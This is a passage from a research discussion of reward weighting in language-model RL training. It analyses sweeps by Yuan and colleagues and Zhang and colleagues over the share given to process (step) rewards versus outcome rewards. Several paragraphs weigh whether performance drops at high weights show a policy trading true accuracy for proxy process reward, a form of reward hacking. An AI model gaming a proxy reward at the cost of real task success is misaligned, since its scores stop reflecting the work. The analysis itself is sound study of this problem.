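In every sweep that included w = 0, some positive weight did better than w = 0. This is consistent with the theorem that raising w can never raise the true return when training is perfect. The theorem applies to the best possible policies on the training problems, whereas the sweeps tested the policies that training actually found, usually on different problems.

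Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that training did not find the best policy at some weights. The model trained with a process share of 0.7 had a higher F1 than the one trained with 0.5, and also did better on quoted passages and format. If it also did better on all the rewards on the training problems, it would have had a higher return on the 0.5 blend than the model trained on that blend. The run at 0.5 therefore probably missed a better policy that the same network could represent. The same comparison applies to the run at 0.3.

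A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can also let a proxy raise the true return, even when training is perfect. Zhang and colleagues used no such penalty, so it can't explain their results, and Yuan and colleagues used only a very weak one. The more likely explanation in both cases is that step rewards made learning easier or helped the models do better on new problems.

If the main benefit is easier learning, a stronger model should need less help. The best weight fell from 0.6 for the 7B model to 0.2 for the 14B model, which fits this idea, but two models on one test are weak evidence.

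The drop in performance at high weights is harder to explain, because it could come from a change in the best policy or from worse training. For *SCRIBE*, a change in the best policy is plausible. If the process score runs from 0 to 1, a model trained at w = 2.33 that loses 10 points of accuracy can keep the same total reward by raising its average process score by only 0.04. The sweep doesn't report process scores, so we can't tell whether this happened.

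In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the proxy scores had little room to rise. Raising the proxy's share of the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered F1 by 1.8 points and raised the score for quoted passages by only 0.001. If F1 stands in for the outcome reward, this change would increase the weighted sum at w = 9 only if the score for reasoning also rose from 0.995 to about 0.999. Noise or worse training is at least as likely to explain the drop in F1 as a trade of true reward for proxy reward.

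In the *OASES* experiments, the process reward closely tracks the true reward, so the best policy should hardly change with the weight. Any drop beyond the peak probably comes from training, or from cases where the last provisional answer differs from the final one. In one case reported by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained only on search found the right final answer, but all three of its provisional answers were wrong, including one copied from an unrelated example in its instructions.
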